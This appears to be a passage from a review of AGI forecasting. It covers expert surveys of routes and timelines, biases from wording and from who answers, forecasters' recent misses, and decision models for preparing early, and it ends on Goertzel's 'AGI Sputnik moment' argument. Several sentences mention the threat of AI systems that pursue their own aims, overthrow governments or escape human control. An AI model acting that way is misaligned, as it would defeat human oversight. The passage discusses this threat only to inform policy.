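Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013: people at a conference on the philosophy of AI, people at two AGI conferences, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in AI. Of the 549 people invited, 170 answered. They chose which approaches might contribute most to a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and could pick any number of the 17 options.

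| Option | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science, the study of how people think | 48% |
| Designs that join several mental abilities in one system | 42% |
| Methods that neuroscientists find in the brain | 42% |
| Neural networks | 40% |
| Faster computers | 37% |
| Very large datasets | 36% |
| Something nobody has thought of yet | 33% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29% |
| Systems based on logic | 21% |
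| Nothing will ever work | 18% |

Scaled deep learning combines neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets. Between 35% and 40% of respondents chose each of these, well below the share who chose cognitive science, which has contributed much less to today's models. The table doesn't show how many people chose all three, and choosing an approach didn't mean expecting it to succeed first. Support for whole brain emulation was 46% at the AGI conferences and 0% among the most cited authors.

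The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published the survey most relevant to this dispute in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But reasoning models had been on sale for only about six months, and respondents had to decide for themselves whether those models counted as a current approach.

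A broader question on the forecasting site Metaculus, Barnett's *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*, had a median answer of 95% among 267 forecasters in October 2024. The mean was 84.8% because a minority gave much lower figures. These results are compatible with the 76%, since deep learning includes LeCun's JEPA and methods that nobody has invented yet. A small market on the betting site Manifold, *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?*, gave 7% to today's network design being enough, 50% to that design plus further breakthroughs, and 38% to a paradigm shift. It had only nine traders, so a single trader could have moved those numbers a long way.

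Metaculus forecasters give brain emulation almost no chance of coming first. The forecast for *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* (2016) stood at 1.3% in October 2025, with 434 participants.

### When experts expected it

Surveys about when artificial general intelligence will arrive are larger and more frequent than surveys about which research route will reach it. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which surveys people who publish in leading AI journals and conferences.

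| Survey | Respondents | Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 (2009) | 21 | Passing the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Müller and Bostrom (2012–13) | 170 | Most professions, at a typical person's level | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| AI Impacts (2016) | 352 | HLMI | – | 2061 | – |
| AI Impacts (2022) | 738 | HLMI | 2029 | 2060 | 2288 |
| AI Impacts (2023) | 2,778 | HLMI | 2027 | 2047 | 2186 |

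The median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, which probably explains much of the change. AI Impacts also invited authors from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two, so the respondents were a somewhat different group.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The paper sums them up as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The answers were nearly two years old when it came out, which is a long time in this field.

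The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is much faster, because the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, asks it new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. The institute also questions members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars.

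The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year for AGI is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The unconditional median falls in the late 2050s, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

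METR published its assessment of Anthropic six months after this survey closed. Mowshowitz reports that many people then reconsidered their forecast dates, and that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. LEAP's experts may have changed their forecasts too, so the 2050 date may no longer reflect their views.

### How wording and selection change the answer

AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year in which the chance of HLMI reaches 50%, and others for the chance that it arrives within a set number of years. The two questions are logically equivalent, but people who answer the second tend to give answers that imply later dates. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such differences in framing shift forecasts by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition is the same. That is as large as the change in forecasts between 2022 and 2023, but framing can't explain that change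 because AI Impacts asks both versions every time.

The answers to a clear question can still be misreported. LEAP asked its members to predict what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%. *Introducing LEAP* reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who was certain that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute revised its report after a reader pointed out the mistake.

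Survey results also depend on how analysts summarise the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. In Müller and Bostrom's data, the median year for a 50% chance was 2040, but the mean of the same answers was 2081 because a few people chose years extremely far ahead.

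Survey results also depend on who answers. Müller and Bostrom got replies from 65% of the people at the AGI conferences but only 29% of the most cited authors, so the AGI group supplied 42% of all answers. Its median was 2040, while the other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. The survey's headline date of 2040 therefore reflects the AGI group's view.

AI Impacts tries harder to avoid selection bias. It writes to every author it can find, describes the topic only vaguely in the invitation, and pays people to take part. About 15% replied in 2023. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace compares those who answered with those who didn't. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to answer and expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, so correcting for them would make the overall forecast earlier. She still says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable.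 Her respondents know about AI, but few have any practice at forecasting.

The largest gap between groups is between Anthropic's staff and the American public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of the company's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Anthropic's employees see what unreleased models can do, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to work there. The survey can't separate these two explanations.

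### The older record

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, some dating back to 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead, and predictors kept choosing that range as the decades passed. Armstrong and Sotala saw good reasons to expect little skill, even from experts. People learn to judge well when they soon find out whether they were right, and nobody predicting AGI had ever received that feedback.

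Surveys show that experts have not always thought AGI was about twenty years away. Müller and Bostrom describe a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists in which the most common answer was more than 50 years. At a conference in 2006, 41% of those who answered thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. People who expect AGI early are probably more likely to publish a prediction, so Armstrong and Sotala's collection of predictions may overstate how optimistic the field was.

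Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys forecast that high-level machine intelligence was 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that all five kinds of expert it reviewed had shortened their forecasts in recent years. If forecasters were using their evidence well, nobody could predict the direction of their next revision. Several years of revisions in one direction suggest that their initial forecasts were too late or that they reacted too slowly to new evidence.

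Forecasts of nearer milestones allow a better test. The 2016 survey asked for dates for 32 specific achievements, such as writing a high-school essay and folding laundry. When Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared these forecasts with events in 2023, they looked "just right" overall. Forecasters in a Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy analysed did worse, underestimating progress on benchmarks but overestimating several other indicators, such as growth in computing power.

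### The last eighteen months

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts of AI developments since early 2025. Todd writes about AGI and belongs to the LEAP panel, so his own forecasts are among those he scored.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
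| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
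| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054. Todd: 7% by December 2027 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. In the LEAP survey that asked about time horizons, the median expert predicted an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but a new model reached 3.1 hours three days before the survey closed. The same experts didn't expect eight hours until 2030. If the horizon reaches six hours by the end of 2026, as Todd predicts, and keeps doubling every four months, it will reach eight hours before March 2027.

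The worst miss was in mathematics. Tetlock and Karger report that LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The panel gave only a 10% chance by 2027, but OpenAI solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and Alpöge proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude in November. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict such a result, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

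Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he placed many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small step, though on the kind of curve that benchmark scores follow, it takes about as much improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Some groups of forecasters have predicted the pace of AI progress correctly, at least a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same forecasters were also close on a test of AI research skills, but 20 points too low on a test of hacking.

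Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. In his view, a reader who expected what they promised in six months to take six to eighteen months would have done well. Their record looks much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which lists one hit and four misses among five settled predictions. The misses include Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The ledger collects only the most publicized claims, and it counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss. The two verdicts can both be right, because company leaders' dates are usually too early, but over this period their errors were smaller than those of people who expected little to happen.

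### A forecast tied to one route and a budget

Ben Goertzel once gave his approach an 80% chance of producing AGI within ten years if it had about $3 million a year. Few forecasts in this field are so specific about method, date and cost. The ten-year total of about $30 million is very little by the standards of today's AI companies.

The forecast is still hard to score. SingularityNET, an organisation Goertzel leads, raised about $36 million in 2017 by selling a cryptocurrency, enough for twelve years at the rate specified in the forecast. But it also spent money on other projects, so people can dispute whether the funding condition was met. If the ten years began with that sale, they end in late 2027. Even a clear failure would be only weak evidence of poor judgment, because well-judged 80% forecasts fail one time in five.

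The figure is also hard to reconcile with Goertzel's own survey. The respondents at AGI-09 doubted that money was the main obstacle. Assuming an extra $100 billion a year in funding moved their dates by only a few years, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014). Several feared that researchers would turn to administration and making money, and recommended modest grants to many groups with different approaches. Goertzel's forecast is consistent with that advice only if his approach needed little more than a small grant.

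Anyone can make an impressive conditional forecast, but it can't be checked if its condition is never met. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that nobody yet knows how far this skill extends to conditional ones.

### From benchmarks to AGI

The recent misses are a reason to move AGI forecasts earlier, but it is hard to say by how much. Scores on FrontierMath reached roughly the level Todd expected for 2030 in about a quarter of the time he had allowed. Shortening LEAP's 24-year wait in the same proportion would move AGI from 2050 to 2032. However, Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. If AGI depends more on the ability to do messy work than on benchmark scores, the record supports a much smaller correction.

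The misses also offer fewer separate lessons than their number suggests, because FrontierMath scores, programming test scores and time horizons all rose with the same models. A forecaster who misjudged the general pace in 2025 would get all of them wrong. Skill at one kind of forecast also may not carry over to another. Superforecasters have the best record on world events, yet they did worse than AI experts on AI progress. Someone who predicts next year's benchmark scores well may be no better than anyone else at predicting when AGI will arrive, especially if the difficulty lies in abilities that no benchmark measures. Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI's arrival, including the AI Futures Project, whose members were surprised by how fast AI research had accelerated.

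Errors about the route don't seem to correlate closely with errors about the date. Müller and Bostrom asked about approaches partly to find out whether people who favoured a particular one would give different dates, and they found no relevant correlation. Their survey didn't test whether respondents were right, but the result suggests that most didn't derive their dates from a view about the route.

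Several individual forecasts also appear too cautious. Todd correctly predicted that the main methods of 2025 would keep working, but his numerical forecasts were too low. Cotra was right about the importance of computing power, but her first median now looks much too late. The researchers at AGI-09 mostly passed over neural networks, and their median for the Turing test was 2040. In 2025, judges in one version of that test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. AI Impacts considered the AGI-09 group highly selected for optimism, yet its median was about fifteen years too late because a route it didn't favour advanced faster than it expected.

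Being wrong about the route matters much more when the forecast date was calculated from it. Sandberg's dates lose their basis if brain scanning stalls, as does Goertzel's 80% estimate if his design fails. But Goertzel's more recent forecast of human-level AGI by 2029 or 2030 could still come true through somebody else's system.

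## What uncertainty about routes implies for preparing now

Governments and companies have to decide how to prepare for AGI before anyone knows which route will reach it, or when. Some people conclude that it is too early to prepare for a machine that may be decades away and may work in a way nobody has thought of. Others think the uncertainty is itself a reason to start. Preparation takes years, they argue, and AGI could arrive with less warning than that, so anyone who waits for experts to agree may start too late. (Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt add that AGI will be harder to influence once a convincing demonstration has set off a race.)

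### What an early start is worth

Suppose AGI would do 100 units of damage to an unprepared country. A five-year preparation programme would cut the damage to 80, but only if it finishes before AGI arrives. The government can start the programme now or in five years.

| When AGI arrives | Damage if the programme starts now | Damage if it starts in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Within five years | 100 | 100 |
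| Five to ten years from now | 80 | 100 |
| More than ten years from now | 80 | 80 |

Starting now makes a difference only if AGI arrives in years five to ten, in which case the benefit is 20. For a forecaster who gives arrival in that period a 25% chance, the expected benefit is 25% of 20, or 5. For one who gives it a 5% chance, the expected benefit is 1. If starting early costs an extra 0.5, both should start now. If it costs an extra 2, only the first should, because the chance would have to be above 10% for the expected benefit to exceed the cost.

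The case for preparing now depends on the probability that AGI will arrive in a particular period. Admitting ignorance can raise or lower that probability, so uncertainty isn't in itself a reason to prepare. Someone who was sure AGI was a century away should take early arrival more seriously once she admits she doesn't know. But if someone who saw a 25% chance of arrival in years five to ten decides she has no idea, and spreads her belief evenly over the next hundred years, that chance drops to 5%. She then has less reason to start now than she did before.

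Forecasters with very different median dates can still agree that preparation should start now. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord converts Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast for TED-AI into presidential terms, giving 28% for the current term, 35% for the next and 13% for the one after. Together with Kokotajlo's median of 2030, these figures imply a chance of roughly 19% for 2032–2036, which would make the early start worth almost 4. The LEAP experts' answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. If that is spread evenly, 2032–2036 gets about 8%, and the early start is worth 1.5. The LEAP experts' median is about two decades later than Kokotajlo's, but at an extra cost of 1, both he and they should start now. Davidson's rule, counting calendar years, gives the same period 1.3%, so someone who relied on it alone wouldn't start now even at an extra cost of 0.5.

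Very short timelines weaken the case for this programme, because it fails if AGI arrives within five years. A forecaster who gives that a 70% chance can expect a benefit of at most 30% of 20, or 6, from starting now, so she should look for something faster. Suppose a one-year measure cuts the damage by only 8, to 92, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives before it is ready. The measure is worth 90% of 8, or 7.2, so she should choose it if she can do only one of the two. A forecaster who gives arrival within five years a 5% chance can expect 19 from the long programme and at most 8 from the quick measure.

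Paul Christiano sees a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows development (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Mowshowitz thinks a plan can't depend on having more time than 2027 may allow, or collapse if nothing decisive happens that year. He hasn't seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it that soon.

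### Which work to do first

Some kinds of preparation keep their value better than others when forecasts turn out wrong. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord says the main reason to wait is nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to know what would help. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer, then learn that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the part she worked on anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research was worth less than a tenth as much then as it would be later.

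Other work is more useful when done early. Correcting a field that is heading in the wrong direction prevents more wasted effort if it happens early. Early training is useful for more years, and an hour of recruiting might lead to a hundred hours of work later. Research that requires a long series of steps may also need an early start, though Ord was least certain about this. He recommended building general resources first, such as money and political influence, and leaving most specialist research for later.

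He assumed there were about 25 to 35 years left. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added a reason to do some specialist work immediately. If AGI comes late, many other people will have time to work on its risks, but if it comes early, only the people already working on them can help. Their work would then be a larger share of the total, and extra work usually achieves most when little has been done.

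His model compares AGI within 20 years ("soon") with AGI 20 to 70 years away ("later"). Nobody knows how hard either safety problem is, so he assumes that the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the work people do on it. An extra unit of work then adds an amount proportional to 1/r, where r is all the work the problem will receive before anyone needs the solution. The value of extra work on the "soon" problem, relative to the "later" one, is the product of three ratios:

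1. p(soon)/p(later), which compares the chances of facing each problem.
2. n(soon)/n(later), which compares how relevant today's work will turn out to be.
3. r(later)/r(soon), which compares the total work each will receive.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, extra work on early AGI was worth about three times as much as extra work on later AGI, even though the researchers thought early AGI much less likely.

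A second model assumes that work attracts more work, so increasing the total done so far by 1% keeps it 1% higher permanently. An extra hour therefore helps more on the problem that has received less work. The median estimate was that the "later" problem had received three times as much, and 0.22 × 3 is 0.66, which slightly favours work on late AGI. Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

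The estimates varied too much for the exact results to be reliable. In the first model, the lowest estimate of each ratio gives 0.12 and the highest gives 153. But the models do show the effect of shorter timelines. If early and late arrival are equally likely, the 0.22 ratio becomes 1, the two results become 15 and 3, and both favour work on early AGI. The advantage is probably smaller in practice, because far more people now work on the risks of current AI than in 2015.

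Ord thinks slow projects are still worth doing. In his Forethought essay, he gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with a one in five chance that it arrives within five years. A book takes about five years to have much influence, so it keeps about 80% of the value it would have without that deadline. He wants governments to hedge more against early arrival, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting slower work. In an interview with Wiblin, he agreed that work aimed at short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but he still favoured a balanced portfolio.

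### Preparation for one route or for all of them

A forecaster who gets the date right can still waste her effort by preparing for the wrong route.

| Preparation | Routes it suits | What remains if another route wins |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for checking a language model's written reasoning | Scaled deep learning | Some of the researchers' skills |
| International limits on AI chips | Any route that needs a lot of computing | Little, if the winning method runs on ordinary computers |
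| Rules on who may scan and copy a brain | Whole brain emulation | Almost nothing |
| Government staff who can test AI systems | All | The staff, who would need new tests |
| Backup systems for hospitals and power grids | All | Everything |

Limits on chips may not constrain every route equally. Every current route uses chips, but a better learning method might need far fewer of them, and Sutton and Javed are aiming for a mind that runs on 20 watts. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that new algorithms are already undermining predictions based on hardware limits. Under Kokotajlo's own proposal, "Plan A", as Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, countries would limit growth to one doubling a year through tradable permits for computing power, and would pause at TED-AI in the mid-2030s. An efficient new method could let a small group get past those limits without buying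 any permits.

Preparing for one route can still be the right choice. Suppose a general measure cuts the damage from 100 to 80 whichever route produces AGI first, while a specialised one cuts it to 60 if that route is scaled deep learning and does nothing otherwise. The specialised measure is better if scaled deep learning has more than a 50% chance of being first. If AGI arrives within five years, scaled deep learning will almost certainly have produced it, since the other routes are much further from AGI. At a 90% chance, the specialised measure cuts the damage by 36 on average, compared with 20 for the general one. If AGI arrives in twenty years and the chance that scaled deep learning produced it is only 40%, the specialised measure's average reduction falls to 16.

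Planners can therefore design urgent measures around today's language models, while ten-year programmes should work for any route. Ord reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He thinks the leading companies, governments and core technologies could all have changed by 2035, and points out that transformers did not exist nine years before he wrote.

### RAND's advice on policies and triggers

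Sarma and colleagues compare forecasts of AGI with the scenarios that defence planners use. Planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. By the same reasoning, governments should build the capacity to respond to several AI futures rather than design everything around one date.

Language models drafted most of the review, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it. Its figures still need checking against their sources. For example, it describes models as well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, but another chapter reports scores of roughly 85% and 70% on that test. The review's advice doesn't depend much on those figures, so readers can judge the advice by its reasoning.

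Some investments make sense whether AGI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or by an unexpected route. These include technical expertise within government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums where countries can coordinate. Whether other policies make sense depends on when AGI arrives. Imposing strict safety requirements immediately makes most sense if AGI is close, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if change is slow. Sarma and colleagues want officials to state these assumptions about timing openly and revisit them.

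They also recommend different evidence for different areas:

| Area | When to act |
|---|---|
| Security | When a system demonstrates a dangerous ability, even if nobody has released it |
| Research, training and computing infrastructure | Continuously, whatever the forecast |
| Jobs and wages | When measurable effects appear, with the means to respond already in place |

A government can wait for unemployment to rise before it pays out more money, but it may need years to pass the laws and set up the offices that make the payments possible, so that work needs to start early.

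Two of the triggers Sarma and colleagues suggest are AI systems that independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and automation of more than half of AI research. Either should make officials reconsider plans that assume a long wait. However, the researchers warn against automatic responses, because people disagree about what a milestone means when it arrives, and earlier milestones passed without much change in policy. Their advice leaves a gap, since officials can easily ignore a trigger that commits them to nothing. A government could close it by promising to make a decision within, say, three months of a trigger, without specifying the decision in advance.

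Some critics reject the common argument that preparing too much does little harm while preparing too little is disastrous. Badly designed rules can protect large companies from small competitors, hinder open-source developers and block the use of AI for defence. Nobody can count the inventions that such rules prevent, so planners may estimate the harm of starting early at a quarter of its true size. People can also use the argument to justify almost any amount of spending, because they can always point to a worse catastrophe.

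### The case for resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, favour preparation that depends as little as possible on the route or the date. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology. They want a broad set of defences and regard resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, as the most neglected.

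In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan make the fullest case for resilience over nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. Nuclear nonproliferation has a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium, but the main techniques for building AI are public. They think restrictions would delay the spread of a dangerous ability by a few months at most. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the restrictions, and the damage would be worse if governments had neglected other defences.

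Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is cybersecurity. When the internet made new kinds of attack possible, teenagers brought down some of its biggest websites. Defenders responded by paying people who reported flaws, fixing software faster and testing it automatically. Free programs had been finding flaws on a superhuman scale for years before language models could, and became standard tools for defence. Kapoor and Narayanan now want similar help for schools, hospitals and power grids. They suggest guarding against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials, since an attacker needs equipment and practical skill as well as information.

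*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. Fixing that would be worthwhile even if AGI never arrived.

Resilience is much less convincing as a complete plan. It works best against people who misuse AI, and it is harder to see how better-defended hospitals would stop an AI that outperformed every human expert and pursued its own aims. Kapoor and colleagues are less worried about AI improving itself rapidly, partly because expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote in their first tests, but a later model could write papers that reviewers accept.

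Resilience is also slow to build. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that it needs many agencies and organisations to work together, which the American government does badly. A programme to protect every hospital could easily take the five years in the example above. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to a new model can help for a short time by giving defenders a head start. Even a few months could matter a lot to anyone who expects artificial general intelligence soon.

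### Present harms, huge losses and waiting

Money and attention spent on AGI can't go to problems that people already have. If the money for an early start could instead prevent present harm worth 3, the forecaster who values that start at 1 should spend it on preventing that harm, and the one who values it at 5 should start preparing. Some preparation avoids this choice because it also helps with present problems. For example, a hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is better off this year. The tradeoff is a much stronger objection to research on a system that might never exist.

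Critics also suspect that the case for preparing depends on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. If the loss includes everyone who might ever live, even a one in a million chance of preventing it can outweigh almost any present need. The decision to prepare then depends on a probability nobody can estimate. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, agree that this reasoning goes too far, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without giving future generations any special weight.

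Jones (2025) tries such a calculation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Spread over twenty years, that is about 5% of GDP a year. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In most of the cases he considers, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk is justified, even when he gives no weight to future generations.

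A 1% risk is not tiny, which largely answers the objection. Whether the spending would work is a harder problem. The figure of 5% of GDP assumes that the spending would remove the whole risk. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, the same calculation would support spending 0.5% of GDP. If nobody knew how to reduce the risk, the calculation would support only research into how to do so.

Waiting can also be valuable, because a government may learn more before it commits. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies this idea to companies adopting AI. If a company can't recover an investment, it should usually expect more than a small profit before investing, because investing gives up the chance to decide later with better information. A small pilot project can be a good compromise if what the company learns will improve the later decision.

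In the worked example, suppose the extra cost is 2 and a forecaster gives arrival in years five to ten a 10% chance. Starting now is worth 10% of 20, or 2, so she breaks even. Now suppose she will learn from a year of research whether the true chance is 0% or 20%, which she thinks are equally likely. If it is 0%, she saves the extra cost. If it is 20%, spread evenly over the five years, she starts a year late and is protected in four of them. That is worth 16% of 20, or 3.2, which leaves 1.2 after the cost. Her average gain from waiting is therefore 0.6, compared with nothing from starting now.

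That only works if the research gives an answer within the year. Ord thinks uncertainty about AGI probably won't clear up until the events have begun, when only crude responses will be possible. If she learned nothing in that year, she would have lost a year of protection. Drafting laws and training a few specialists is often a better compromise, because it costs little and might shorten the programme from five years to three if she later decides to go ahead.

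Preparing could also bring AGI closer. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about progress in computer chips and became a target that companies felt they had to meet. Forecasts of early AGI can attract money and researchers in the same way. If publicity for the five-year programme moved 1% of the probability from later years into the next five, it would reduce the programme's expected benefit by 0.2, because the programme would be too late in those cases. A shift of 5% would reduce it by 1, eliminating the entire gain the more sceptical forecaster expected. Forecasts can also have the opposite effect if they persuade governments to slow development. Resilience has an advantage because hospitals can improve their defences without anyone announcing a date for AGI.

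### Why Kokotajlo and Erdil both want a plan

In November 2026 Dwarkesh Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, writes that he had planned on a debate but that they agreed much more than he expected. Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that AI speeds up its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave around 20%.

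Both men thought either figure was high enough to require a workable plan. They also thought the United States should stop antagonising China if it may later need China to sign a treaty on superintelligence. Counting only the years before 2029, a measure that was ready in time and reduced the damage by 10 units would be worth at least 5 units to Kokotajlo and about 2 to Erdil. Both would want it if its burden were 1 unit, and improving relations with China might be a fairly small burden.

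Kokotajlo and Erdil still disagree about expensive measures. Kokotajlo thinks humanity will probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially, while Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. If a pause cost 4 and reduced the damage by the same 10, Kokotajlo should support it and Erdil should oppose it. They also disagree about how well future AI systems will treat people, so they may expect different amounts of damage. Erdil's median forecast of 2040 leaves time for a five-year programme to finish.

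## The argument that a first convincing demonstration changes the race

Erdil's view that it is too early to pause makes sense only if governments could still impose a pause later. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt argued in 2012 that they couldn't, because a convincing demonstration of AGI would set off a race too fast for diplomats to catch up with. Goertzel calls such a demonstration an AGI Sputnik moment, after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 started the space race.

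### A plan for raising $25 million

The LessWrong wiki entry *AGI Sputnik Moment* traces the phrase to a 2011 interview between Goertzel and the AI researcher Hugo de Garis. Goertzel had already used it in an October 2010 blog post, *What Would It Take to Move Rapidly Toward Beneficial Human-Level AGI?* He wanted $25 million for OpenCog, the open-source project that later became Hyperon. The money would pay 33 people for five years and cover their computers and office. They would build an "AGI toddler", a character in a virtual world that could respond sensibly when asked to build something surprising out of blocks.

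Goertzel knew people rich enough to fund his AGI project, and some would have done so if they had been confident it would succeed. But a donor who consulted an AI expert at the local university would probably hear that human-level AI was centuries away. Goertzel's 900-page book on the design was too long for donors to read, and he admitted that it didn't prove the design would work. He concluded that, barring luck, only an amazing demonstration would persuade them, but he needed the money to build one.

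The idea therefore began as a fundraising strategy, and Goertzel had an interest in believing that one good demonstration would attract a lot of money. Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020) reported that he still saw lack of funding as a main obstacle. Pitt also worked on OpenCog, so both men stood to lose from a ban on AGI research. These interests don't make them wrong, but they are a reason to check each step of the argument separately.

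### The definition and the steps

*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) defines an AGI Sputnik moment as a technological achievement that makes it widely evident to the public and policymakers that useful human-level AGI is possible in the short to medium term. The achievement doesn't have to be an AGI itself, and Goertzel hoped a virtual toddler would be enough.

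The definition depends on what people come to believe. If a system ought to convince everyone that AGI is near but most people shrug, no Sputnik moment has happened. Goertzel's blog post, the 2011 interview and the 2012 paper together make four claims:

1. Some achievement will convince the public and policymakers that AGI is near.
2. Money and talented people will then pour into AGI research.
3. They will go to the kind of research that produced the demonstration, and carry it past rivals such as brain simulation.
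4. Governments will then be unable to stop AGI research with a ban.

Someone can accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, the claim about bans doesn't depend on the claim about rivals, because a race along several routes would be at least as hard to ban as a race along one.

### Whether people would recognise the moment

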